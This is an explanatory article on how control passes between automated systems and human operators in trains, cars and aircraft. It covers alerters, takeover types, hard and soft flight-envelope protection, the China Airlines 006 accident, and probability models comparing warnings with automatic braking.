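# Reversible transfer of control between automated systems and human operators

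## What a transfer of control is

A dead man's switch stops a train when its driver no longer responds. American locomotives do this with an alerter, which sounds an alarm in the cab if the driver hasn't touched a control for a set time. If the driver then doesn't move a control or press a reset button, the alerter brakes the train and cuts the engine to idle, as the US rail regulator describes in *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015).

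A transfer of control is a change in whether a person or an automated system is directing. It can go in either direction, and either side can start it. For example, an alerter brakes a train, an autopilot hands an aircraft back to its pilot, a car brakes before its driver has reacted, or a software agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer for a user) stops and waits for the user to step in. The person meant to be directing the system, whether pilot, driver or user, is its operator. Most of the early thinking on the subject came from aviation and industrial control, and work on cars came later. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, found that the experiments on drivers fell mostly into two periods: the late 1990s, when researchers expected special automated lanes on motorways, and the years after 2010.

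### Control and authority

A party has control if it is steering now, and authority if it is entitled to decide who steers, though ordinary speech does not separate the two. A train driver waiting at a platform could move the train, but *Other procedures (OTH)*, a chapter of the European Railway Agency's handbook for drivers, allows departure only after the driver has received an authorisation. If the authorisation is late and no reason has been given, the driver must contact the signaller. The signaller decides whether the train moves, not who drives it, but there is the same sort of separation between operating the controls and having authority over their use.

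A machine can have either without the other. A car that suggests switching on its cruise control has no authority, and Lu and colleagues attribute the resulting transfer to the driver because the driver makes the decision. An emergency braking system has the authority to briefly control the brakes, within limits its designers set in advance.

An operator with formal authority over a system may have little actual control over it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), a study of US policy on weapons and vehicles, separates direct control (how far the system depends on a human, for instance whether an operator can override its decision) from indirect control (how far one can trust the system's performance). It quotes an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which observed that an operator who presses a button by reflex to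 approve every strike the weapon recommends is exercising little judgement, if any. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) adds capability and responsibility to authority and control, and stresses that all four should be consistent with one another. They are inconsistent when, for example, a sleeping driver has full authority over a car, or an operator takes the blame for a machine that nobody on board could stop.

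### Trading and sharing

Two parties can divide the work of steering by taking turns or by acting together. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in calling the first trading and the second sharing. Pilots trade control when they fly the take-off by hand, hand over to the autopilot for the cruise and take control back for the descent. In sharing, a machine may add to the operator's strength, as power steering does, or lighten the work, as a lane-keeping system does when it nudges the steering wheel towards the middle of the lane. The operator can also help the machine, as in aircraft that let the pilot add force to an autopilot manoeuvre that seems too weak.

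Lu and colleagues draw the distinction as a diagram of switches and weights. For steering, the diagram comes to a simple sum:

u = S_d · K_d · u_d + S_a · K_a · u_a

Here u_d is the driver's steering signal, u_a is the automation's, and u is the signal that reaches the wheels. Each S is a switch, either 1 (on) or 0 (off), and each K is a weight. Under trading, one switch is on, the other is off, and both weights are 1. Under sharing, both switches are on, and the weights determine how much each signal counts. If both switches are off, neither the driver nor the automation is steering, and the car may attempt a preprogrammed minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as coming to a stop.

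A second sum of the same form covers speed, so a transfer can involve only steering or only speed. If a car turns off its lane-keeping and turns on its cruise control at the same moment, the driver takes over steering while the car takes over speed. Inagaki would call driving with cruise control sharing, since the driver and the machine each do part of the driving. Lu and colleagues would say that each task has a single controller. The choice of term matters little as long as it is clear which task is meant.

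The diagram doesn't show what sets the switches, as its makers point out. Control can be thought of as the position of the switches, and authority as the right to move them. Engineers use "arbitration" to mean the rule or mechanism that determines whose command takes effect when the two parties disagree.

### Four types of transfer

*A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) sorts transfers into four types by who starts the transfer and who has control afterwards.

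| Type | Who starts it | Who has control afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver takes control | Driver | Driver | The driver notices that the automation has missed an obstacle and seizes the wheel |
| Driver hands over | Driver | Machine | The driver switches on cruise control on a motorway |
| Machine hands over | Machine | Driver | The car detects an accident ahead that it cannot cope with and signals the driver to steer or brake |
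| Machine takes control | Machine | Machine | The car takes over from a driver who is having a heart attack |

The signal in the accident example is a takeover request. In a machine-initiated takeover, the machine takes control without being asked, as in the heart attack example or when the alerter brakes.

Lu and de Winter regard handing over control, by either side, as riskier than taking it, because whoever takes control is usually ready for it and whoever receives it may not be. They suggest that this is why simulator experiments have concentrated on machines that hand over to drivers. *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, by Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, describes a typical experiment. Twenty people sat in a driving simulator and answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself. Takeover requests came 5, 10 or 30 seconds before the event that required them.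 The car would have slowed and pulled over if a driver had ignored the request for long enough, but none did.

The scheme's boundaries are not sharp. Changing the set speed of a cruise control is not a transfer, because the machine still controls the pedals afterwards. Looking away from the road is not a transfer either, although it greatly affects how the next transfer will go. It can even be unclear who started a transfer. Suppose the rules of a future motorway require every car that joins a convoy to give control to its automation. Lu and de Winter classified this as a machine-initiated takeover, but a year later Lu and colleagues used it as an example of a driver handing over control.

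### Optional and mandatory transfers

Lu and colleagues share this scheme with Schwarz and colleagues, but the two groups define its last distinction, between optional and mandatory transfers, differently. For Lu and colleagues, a transfer is optional when no rule requires it and the driver prefers it, and mandatory when a rule or somebody's inability to drive requires it. Every transfer a machine starts is therefore mandatory, because a machine acts on rules its designers built in and has no preferences. For Schwarz and colleagues, a transfer is optional if skipping it would do no harm, and mandatory if missing it would lead to a crash or near-crash.

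These definitions classify some important cases differently. Some traffic-jam assistants of the mid-2010s switched themselves off after the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. Under Lu and colleagues' definition, this transfer was mandatory because a rule required it. But if the driver was watching the road with hands in lap, leaving the automation on would not necessarily have caused harm, so the transfer was optional under Schwarz and colleagues' definition. The definitions also disagree about an alerter that brakes a train whose driver is wide awake, because the rule requires the takeover but the situation does not.

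### What "reversible" can mean

To call a takeover reversible may mean any of three things, and they protect the operator to very different degrees.

Immediate reversibility means the operator can cancel the machine's action at once and without giving a reason. For example, a driver can override a lane-keeping system by turning the wheel against it, or switch off cruise control. Engineers call a machine's intervention "soft protection" if the operator can override it and "hard protection" if not.

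Under conditional reversibility, the operator regains control after doing something that the designer or regulator has specified. *Alerters*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations on high-speed trains, sets such a condition. If the driver does not acknowledge the alerter, the train applies its full service brake and keeps it on until the train stops. The crew can retrieve control before then only by acknowledging the alerter and using the controls to command a brake application themselves. The condition is well chosen because completing both steps is some evidence that a person in the cab is responsive, which the missed acknowledgment had put in doubt.

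Sometimes only a third party can give control back. For example, a computer account may lock after too many wrong passwords and stay locked until an administrator reopens it. Until then, even the account's rightful owner is in a lockout, a state in which the system refuses or ignores the operator's commands.

Being able to prevent a takeover is different from being able to interrupt one. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that sounds a "pull-up" warning when the aircraft is heading for the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does not intervene. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the avoidance manoeuvre. The pilot can therefore prevent the takeover, but this does not show whether the pilot could interrupt the manoeuvre once it had begun.

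A transfer of control is also distinct from its effects, which can remain after the operator regains control. A machine that wrongly aborted a take-off could return the throttles to the pilots a second later, but the aircraft would already have used much of the runway.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any system that can take control without the operator's permission can make two kinds of mistake. It can fail to take over when it should, as when a fault lets an alerter reset itself although the driver has done nothing. It can also take over when it should not, which is called a false lockout if it shuts out an operator who was fit and entitled to act.

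The alerter's timer shows why a designer who reduces one of these errors tends to increase the other. The 2013 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the interval in seconds at 2400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, give or take 10 seconds. That is 40 seconds at 60 miles per hour and 80 seconds at 30. At either speed, a train whose driver has collapsed may run about two-thirds of a mile before the alarm sounds. Halving the interval would halve that distance, but it would also double how often a healthy driver on a quiet stretch of line, with little to do at the controls, has to prove that he or she is awake. Each extra alarm is another chance for the driver to miss the reset and stop the train unnecessarily.

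Any machine that takes over from unfit drivers has to infer unfitness from a sign, such as the time x since the last control movement, and it takes over when x exceeds some threshold t. Fit drivers are sometimes still for a long time and unfit ones sometimes twitch, so the values of x for the two groups overlap. The chance of missing an unfit driver is P(x ≤ t | unfit), and the chance of overruling a fit one is P(x > t | fit). Raising t increases the first and reduces the second.

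The threshold for taking over depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let M be the harm from a missed takeover, F the harm from a needless one, and p the probability, given the sign, that the driver is unfit. Taking over has the lower expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or when p exceeds F/(F + M). If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a needless takeover, the machine should act at a probability of about 1 per cent, and at that threshold it will be wrong about a hundred times for each time it is right. Needless takeovers also outnumber warranted ones because real emergencies are rare. Suppose that a driver is unfit at one check in 10,000, and that the machine judges fit and unfit drivers correctly 99 per cent of the time. In 10,000 checks it will make about one warranted takeover and about a hundred needless ones.

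Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. A warning stage can too, because checking whether the driver responds to an alarm distinguishes a driver who is merely still from one who is unconscious far better than a timer does. But warnings take time. Inagaki notes that when an engine fails during take-off, the pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to stop, which leaves too little time for the system to warn them and wait for a response.

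Reversibility also affects this calculation. If a fit operator can cancel a needless takeover at once, F is small, so the machine can act on weaker evidence. But an operator who is confused, half-conscious or malicious could also cancel a takeover that was right.

People who accept all this still disagree about who should have the final say. One view, which Inagaki reports as the principle of human-centred automation, is that the human must remain the final authority over the machine. Another is that the machine may take control without consent when the human is failing and would otherwise come to harm, an exception that Lu and de Winter accept. A third is that the person at the controls must be unable to reverse some takeovers, because that person may be the danger. The three views differ on whether a machine can recognise incapacity, how quickly a person can resume control, what makes an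 override usable under pressure, how much harm wrongful takeovers do, and what changes when the operator may be hostile.

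## The view that the human should always have the final say

Billings (1991) set out the principle of human-centred automation for NASA in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, quotes the principle's usual wording, "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation", and credits it to David Woods in 1989 and to a later book by Billings.

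Billings takes it as an axiom of civil aviation that the pilot in command bears ultimate responsibility for the flight, and US regulations give that pilot almost unlimited authority. His other requirements follow from this axiom. Pilots must be involved in a flight to command it, and they need information to be involved. Because automation fails, they must also be able to monitor it, which they can do only if it normally behaves predictably. The automation should monitor the pilot too, but its role is to alert the pilot to mistakes, such as a wrong navigation entry.

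A pilot can have the final say without flying by hand. Yaw dampers on jets, for example, work continuously to stop the nose swinging from side to side, without the pilot's attention. For larger decisions, Billings distinguishes management by consent from management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation waits for the pilot's approval before each new phase. The Airbus A320, for example, will not begin a programmed descent until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation carries on unless the pilot objects. Billings leans towards consent because it keeps pilots involved, though he worries that they will come to give it without thinking.

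"Always" is slightly stronger than what he wrote. Under his guideline, designers should not take away a pilot's authority to exceed normal operating limits "without truly compelling reasons", which allows that such reasons might exist.

### The driver's duty of control

Road law comes close to requiring that the human have the final say. Article 13 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control "in all circumstances" and to be able to perform the required manoeuvres at all times. Article 8 requires them to be physically and mentally fit to drive. The United Nations lists 91 parties to the treaty.

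These articles impose duties on the driver and do not mention a right to overrule the car. But a driver could hardly fulfil those duties in a car that did not respond to the steering wheel, so the articles seemed to forbid such a car. UNECE's *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014), a proposal before the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sought to remove the conflict. Under the resulting amendment to Article 8, which the parties accepted in 2015, a driving system complies if it meets international technical rules for vehicles or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty therefore does not require an override.

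A second amendment, Article 34 bis, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with national technical and traffic rules. The UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) defines such a system as hardware and software that exercises "dynamic control" of a vehicle on a sustained basis. The parties accepted the article in January 2022. The UK government (2021) called it "merely clarificatory", arguing that the treaty had already left enough room for automated vehicles. Whether the article changed the treaty or only clarified it, the treaty alone no longer guarantees the driver the final say, so anyone who thinks drivers should have it must argue for it.

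### What the designers did not foresee

One argument, made in the National Research Council's study of air traffic control, *Flight to the Future* (1997), is that neither a machine nor its designer can foresee everything in a complex environment, so the operator's experience and judgement will be needed. Billings gives examples from airliners, including the DC-10 that reached Sioux City in 1989 after a catastrophic engine failure. The failure destroyed the hydraulics that moved the control surfaces, so the crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines.

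Billings also argued in 1991 that people can reason under uncertainty and learn from experience, while computers can respond to new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains. His description of computers is now dated, but the argument for giving humans the final say does not depend on it. Even a very capable machine works towards goals and within limits that somebody set beforehand, and those may not suit the situation.

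The argument shows that people need room to act in situations the designers did not foresee, but it does not support them in more ordinary disagreements, where the machine is doing what it should and the pilot has misread the situation. A designer would like to give the human the final say in the first case and the machine the final say in the second. But a machine could reliably recognise unforeseen situations only if its designers had foreseen them, so one rule has to cover both cases.

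### Responsibility and authority

The second argument is about fairness. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings saying of air traffic controllers that "you cannot hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority". On this view, controllers must have the authority because they will take the blame.

Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports her point that US rules hold the pilot in command legally responsible for a flight's outcome, however much automation is in use and even if the pilot is on the ground. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) base a design rule called "Defer to People" on the same kind of responsibility. Users answer for what a system does, so they must be able to take full control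 of it. The rule also covers influence, because a person misled by a recommendation may have an override and never think to use it. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo drew this and thirteen other rules from about 120 articles and revised them after trials with practitioners, but they say the set still needs empirical evaluation.

The premise that fairness requires responsibility and authority to match is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish that the operator should always have the final say. One can also make them match by giving the operator less responsibility instead of more authority. For example, if a manufacturer were responsible for everything its car did during automated driving, fairness would not require giving the driver an override. The argument is therefore strongest where the law still holds the operator responsible, as it does in aviation.

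### Faults that nobody can overrule

Machines also fail, and a fault can lead to an accident if nobody can overrule the machine. Billings's clearest example is a device fitted to some older propeller aircraft that were hard to control if an engine failed just after take-off. The device sensed the loss of thrust and turned the propeller blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It gave vital help when it worked, but once the pilots had armed it, it acted independently of them, and several accidents happened after it shut down working engines.

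He found the same flaw in newer equipment. Some electronic engine controllers cut an engine to idle when they detected it spinning too fast, even if no other engine was running, and the pilot could not lock out the feature. He called this potentially "insubordinate" automation. Later cases include the Boeing 737 MAX, which Jalaeian and colleagues cite in support of their rule, and Qantas flight 72.

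Pilots also make mistakes, and if nothing can overrule them, those mistakes can end in accidents. The fact that machines fail therefore supports giving the human the final say only if the human is more likely to catch the machine's errors than the machine is to catch the human's. This is very plausible when a sensor gives a false reading on a clear day, because the pilot can look out of the window. At night or in cloud, the pilot may have no better information than the machine does.

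### Firm limits and limits that yield

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads that it can safely fly, and designers have had to decide whether the pilot can override them. Billings traces the disagreement over how strict the limits should be to fighter aircraft. The American F-16 had limits that its pilot could not exceed, while the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 let the pilot exceed theirs but handled progressively worse as the limit approached.

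In airliners, Airbus adopted hard protection with the A320 and Boeing adopted soft protection with the 777. The table compares the two when everything is working, which Airbus calls normal law. One g is the load on the aircraft in level flight.

| What the pilot does | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls steeply | The bank stops at 67 degrees, even with the stick held fully over | Past about 35 degrees the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling |
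| Pulls back at low speed | The nose rises only as far as it can without a stall | The control column becomes heavier and then shakes, but a pilot who keeps pulling can stall the aircraft |
| Pulls back at high speed | The load stops at 2.5 g with the flaps in | The pilot has to pull harder for each extra g, but meets no fixed stop |
| Dives too fast | The computers raise the nose, and the pilot cannot hold it down | The pilot can hold the dive by continuing to push |

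Billings notes that an A320 pilot can get past the limits only by switching off parts of the flight control computers, which is little use to somebody who has seconds to avoid a collision. The MD-11, an airliner of the same period, had soft protection, so its pilots could get past the limits by applying extra force to the controls.

Airbus's limits also depend on working sensors and computers. If these fail, the aircraft drops into what Airbus calls alternate law. The load limit remains, but the limits on bank and pitch are lost. The firm barrier against stalling is replaced by a nose-down tendency that the pilot can overcome or, in some failures, by a warning alone. In direct law, the next step down, the stick moves the control surfaces directly and no protection remains. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, and the aircraft dropped into alternate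 law. Its crew then held the nose up until it stalled, and it fell into the Atlantic. Pilots used to an aircraft that cannot stall therefore lose that protection when something else has already gone wrong. Boeing's protections also drop out after failures, but its pilots lose less because they can stall the aircraft even when everything is working.

Billings preferred soft limits. He cited a pilot who avoided a collision with an abrupt turn at 50 degrees of bank, and several crews who exceeded the legal load limits and nearly always recovered the aircraft, though with damage. The turn is weak evidence against Airbus, whose 67-degree limit would have allowed it. The overloads are better evidence, because a firm limit would have prevented those manoeuvres. The rules require airliners to withstand 2.5 g undamaged and 1.5 times that load without breaking, so a pilot about to hit the ground may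 be able to avoid it by exceeding 2.5 g and accepting some damage.

Defenders of firm limits reply that such a pilot usually needs as much lift as the wings can produce, and that firm limits make it easier to get. An A320 pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will hold the aircraft just short of a stall or at 2.5 g, whichever comes first. A 777 pilot has to judge by feel how far to pull, and a frightened pilot may pull too little, or so much that the aircraft stalls and loses lift. Firm limits prevent pilots from using the reserve of strength above 2.5 g, but they let every pilot use everything below it. Billings conceded that such emergencies are too rare for the evidence to settle the matter easily.

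### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific before its captain regained control. The aircraft had no fly-by-wire protection to limit the force he could use. Loads reached about 5 g, twice the A320's limit. On the face of it, the flight is a good case for letting pilots exceed designers' limits.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how an aircraft flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet lost power in its outer right engine. The captain told the flight engineer to try restarting it, although the maximum altitude for a restart was 30,000 feet. The aircraft began to slow on its three remaining engines. The dead engine was also pulling the nose to the right, and the autopilot could not use the rudder to correct this, so it held the left wing down instead,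 as Inagaki explains. The pilots were watching the airspeed and did not notice how much the autopilot was correcting.

The captain then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled right and dived into cloud. His attitude indicator, the instrument that shows which way up an aircraft is, swung to the vertical, and the crew concluded that the instruments had failed. But they saw no failure warnings, and the captain recalled that the first officer's indicator and the standby one looked the same as his. He pulled back while the speed rose above the aircraft's maximum, fell to between 80 and 100 knots, and rose above the maximum again. At about 11,000 feet the aircraft came out of the cloud and he saw the horizon. He had it stable at 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

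The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, with his over-reliance on the autopilot a contributing factor. The flight is therefore poor support for the argument from unforeseen situations. Designers had foreseen the loss of an engine, and the crew had a checklist for it. The crew saved the aircraft once they knew which way was up, and three instruments had apparently shown this all along.

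Nor is it clear that the recovery needed more than a firm limit would have allowed. The lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the airspeed, so the highest load an aircraft can reach is roughly

n = (V / V_s)²

where V is its speed and V_s its stalling speed in level flight. The 747 stalled at about 155 knots and came out of the cloud at about 180, which gives n ≈ 1.35. At that point the captain could not have pulled 2.5 g if he had tried. The heavy loads must have come from faster flight, most likely from the pulls in cloud, when he did not know which way up he was. A gentler pull might have cost too much height, and the crew's account cannot exclude that. But the same pulling also took the aircraft far below its stalling speed, which a firm limit is there to prevent.

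A firm limit on bank would probably have kept the aircraft from rolling over. A soft limit might have done so too, because the captain was not trying to roll and would have had no reason to fight the wheel's resistance. The accident is a strong argument for having some protection, but it gives little reason to prefer one kind over the other.

### What pilots' associations ask for

Pilots' associations defend the human's final say, but not all of them reject automatic action. *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014) sets out the position of IFALPA, their international federation, on autopilots that avoid other aircraft by themselves. Most airliners carry equipment that warns of a nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb or descend. The pilot should start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the advice then changes. The equipment in the two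 aircraft coordinates its advice so that one climbs while the other descends, and a pilot who does the opposite can cause a collision. Inagaki describes such a collision over southern Germany in 2002, in which one crew descended as advised and the other also descended, although its equipment had advised it to climb.

European regulators had recently certified an autopilot mode for the Airbus A380 that follows the advice automatically. IFALPA was in effect content for the autopilot to act first as long as the pilot could override it. It accepted that the mode avoids opposite reactions and overreactions, but asked for a warning before the aircraft changes its path and for the pilot to be able to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre. It also wanted the system inactive below 1,500 feet above the ground, to reduce nuisance activations during take-off and landing.

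The associations are much less accommodating on crew numbers. ALPA's *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (2025) opposes plans to let airliners fly with one pilot at the controls during the cruise. The North American union wants two rested pilots on the flight deck at all times. According to a study it cites from an aerospace medicine journal, current technology cannot reliably detect an incapacitated pilot, no proven system monitors a lone pilot's alertness, and nobody has the data to predict the effects on fatigue.

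Both bodies represent pilots, but they have more at stake in a rule requiring two pilots, which protects many jobs, than in a disconnect button for collision avoidance, which protects none. ALPA has more than 80,000 members, and its press release, which calls single-pilot flight "insane", is advocacy. But the release also quotes the European Union's aviation safety agency, which had been considering the idea and concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that it would be as safe as flying with two pilots. That finding carries more weight because the agency has no members to protect.

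### When the operator cannot answer

ALPA would have another pilot take over from an incapacitated one. Most drivers have nobody to take over, and a second pilot does not help when there is too little time for anyone to act. A person who is unconscious, or has only two seconds to act, cannot exercise a final say. In Inagaki's comparison of warning times, an airliner's collision advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and an urgent ground warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before impact, but a car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before the crash. Building on Sheridan's work, he lets authority pass to the machine in such cases.

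This objection is weaker if the final say is a veto, because the machine can then act at once, even when the pilot is unconscious. But deciding whether to veto a manoeuvre can take as long as deciding to perform it, so a veto does little for a driver who has two seconds to react.

The objection also undermines two of the three arguments for the principle. An unconscious pilot cannot contribute knowledge that the designers lacked, and nobody would blame that pilot for what the aircraft did next. The argument from faults still holds, because a machine may wrongly classify a pilot as unconscious and lock the pilot out, leaving the pilot unable to correct the error.

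## The view that the machine may take over when the human fails

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) accept human-centred automation as a general approach, but use probability theory to argue that safety sometimes requires a machine to take authority without the human's consent.

Inagaki and Sheridan also answer the argument from responsibility. They doubt that it is wise to blame a driver who had no time to prevent a crash merely because he or she had full authority over the car.

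### Omissions and wrong actions

Inagaki and Sheridan divide control actions into those a situation requires, those it allows and those it rules out. A driver can therefore go wrong by omitting an action the situation requires or by starting one it rules out. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, compares these to errors of omission and commission. For example, a distracted driver might not brake when the car ahead brakes sharply, or a driver might start to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind.

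When a driver fails to brake or is making a dangerous lane change, the machine can either warn the driver or act. It can apply the brakes in the first case and oppose the steering in the second. Under hard protection the car ignores the driver's steering for a while, and under soft protection it only stiffens the wheel.

Inagaki and Sheridan think it would be almost obvious that the computer may act if it never made mistakes, because people sometimes ignore warnings and always need time to understand them. But real computers make mistakes, so Inagaki and Sheridan work out how often each kind of support would prevent an accident and how often it would intervene wrongly.

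### When the driver fails to brake

U means that the traffic is unsafe and S that it is safe. A means that the driver is braking and NA that the driver is taking no action. Quotation marks indicate the computer's classification, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies traffic as unsafe when it is unsafe, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it does so when the traffic is safe. The computer checks the traffic first. If it finds danger, it checks the driver, and it intervenes only if it also finds that the driver is not braking.

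Suppose that the traffic is unsafe and the driver is not braking. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger, recognises that the driver has not reacted, and gets the driver to act. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's two checks fail independently, so the probabilities multiply:

P(warning prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver acts | warning)

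Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's response, so the last term drops out:

P(braking prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Inagaki and Sheridan. If P("U"|U) is 0.98 and P("NA"|NA) is 0.99, automatic braking prevents 0.98 × 0.99, or 97.0 per cent, of these accidents. If 80 per cent of drivers heed a warning, warnings prevent 77.6 per cent.

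The model could not have shown the warning to be better, because multiplying by another probability never increases a product. It also assumes that automatic braking always works once the computer triggers it, and that the computer detects danger equally well whether or not the driver has missed it. But low sun can blind a camera and a driver at the same time, which would make the machine least reliable when the driver most needed it.

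### The cost of braking for nothing

The computer can intervene wrongly in two ways. It may fail to notice that the driver is already braking, but Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, because a car can easily sense its own brake pedal. The result would in any case be only slightly stronger braking than the driver expected. It is more serious if the computer mistakes safe traffic for unsafe while the driver is, quite rightly, not braking. This has the probability

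P(wrong intervention) = P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

The formula is the same for warnings and braking, but the consequences of errors differ. A false warning annoys the driver and may lead to distrust of the system, while false braking may cause the car behind to hit the braking car.

Inagaki and Sheridan do not put these consequences on a common scale with the accidents prevented, and doing so can reverse the choice between automatic braking and warnings. Suppose, again for illustration, that the computer misreads safe traffic 1 per cent of the time, and that one check in 10,000 finds a driver who is failing to brake in an emergency. A million checks would then include 100 emergencies. Automatic braking would prevent about 97 accidents and warnings about 78, but the computer would also brake when it should not about 9,900 times. If one false braking in 400 led to a rear-end collision as bad as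 the accidents prevented, automatic braking would cause about 25 collisions while preventing about 19 more accidents than warnings would. If the figure were one in 1,000, it would cause about 10 collisions and would be the better choice.

More generally, let r be the share of checks that find such an emergency, H the harm done by an accident, and E the extra harm done by a false braking compared with a false warning. With the same error rates, braking is better when

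0.194 × r × H > 0.0099 × (1 − r) × E

H must be more than about 510 times E if there is one emergency in every 10,000 checks, but only about 51 times E if there is one in every 1,000.

This comparison somewhat favours warnings, because only about one in a hundred would be genuine, and drivers who learned this would be unlikely to keep heeding 80 per cent of them. If they heeded only 50 per cent, automatic braking would be better once an accident did more than about 204 times as much harm as the extra harm of a false braking. The case for letting the machine act therefore depends a good deal on how rarely it brakes in safe traffic. Cutting that error from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the false brakings to about 990 and still prevent as many accidents.

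Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could make fewer such mistakes by collecting information for longer and deciding as late as possible. Waiting suits automatic braking better than warnings, since a driver who gets a later warning has less time to respond.

### When the driver starts the wrong manoeuvre

For lane changes, the computer makes its checks in the opposite order. It first detects that the driver is about to change lanes, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the next lane is safe. A now means that the driver is starting the manoeuvre. Let d = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) be the probability that the computer detects both the manoeuvre and the danger. Let w be the probability that the driver gives up the lane change after a warning, and s the probability that the driver does so after feeling the wheel stiffen.

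| Response | Probability of preventing the collision | What happens if the lane change was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | d × w | The driver hears a needless warning |
| Soft protection | d × s | The driver has to push harder to change lanes |
| Hard protection | d | The driver cannot change lanes for the moment |

Hard protection comes first for the same reason that automatic braking did. Soft protection is better than a warning if s is greater than w, which only an experiment can show. Hard protection, soft protection and a warning all have the same probability of wrongly opposing a safe lane change, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S).

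The computer may also intervene when the driver does not intend to change lanes. This error is more likely than one about braking, because the computer has to infer the driver's intention early from signs such as glances. It may not matter much with hard or soft protection, since a driver who does not turn the wheel will not feel the resistance. But if the system sounds an alert whenever it stiffens the wheel, the driver gets a needless warning.

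Inagaki and Sheridan describe the harm from wrong hard protection as a lost chance to change lanes, but it could be much greater if the driver was steering round debris that the car had not detected. This is the designers' blind spot again, and it matters more here than in the braking case, because a driver who has started a manoeuvre may have a reason for it, while one who has failed to brake may not have seen the danger.

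### What drivers accepted in a simulator

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, compared warnings, machine action and no support in a driving simulator. Warnings and machine action each helped prevent accidents, but drivers' acceptance of them depended on the situation. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, report numbers that very probably come from the same experiment. The three conditions and the type of simulator match, and they thank Nagai for collecting and analysing the data.

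Ten students aged 21 to 24, all regular drivers, drove at about 80 km/h round a simulated motorway with two lanes in each direction. Every three seconds they had to add two single-digit numbers aloud, a task meant to make them less aware of the traffic. In one scenario, their lane was closed ahead and a faster car was in their blind spot when they started to change lanes. The machine responded with hard protection, which cancelled their steering and kept them in lane. In the other scenario, a car cut in front of them and braked hard, and the machine applied the brakes. Each driver met each danger twice under each condition, so collisions are counted out of 20 for each combination of danger and condition.

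| Danger | No support | Spoken warning | Machine acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster car in the blind spot | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Car cuts in and brakes | 7 | 2 | 0 |

After each condition, the drivers used a ten-point scale to rate how effective and acceptable the support was. For the car that cut in, their ratings of automatic braking and of warnings did not differ significantly. For the lane change, they rated hard protection about as effective as warnings but significantly less acceptable (p = 0.018), even though the computer in these experiments never misread the traffic or the driver.

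Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that forbids what they want to do. The experiment fits this explanation, but the drivers may instead have disliked being surprised more than being stopped. In the lane-change scenario, the approaching car was hidden, so a driver who found that the wheel would not turn could not easily see why. In the braking scenario, the reason was directly ahead. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai concluded that participants accepted machine-initiated action as long as it could not surprise them. *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) also reports that drivers did not always appreciate safety interventions whose intent they failed to understand. A fair test of the two explanations would have the machine forbid a manoeuvre while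 the driver could plainly see the danger.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If drivers object to being forbidden, a designer should let them override the machine, but if they object to being surprised, telling them what the machine is doing as it acts might be enough.

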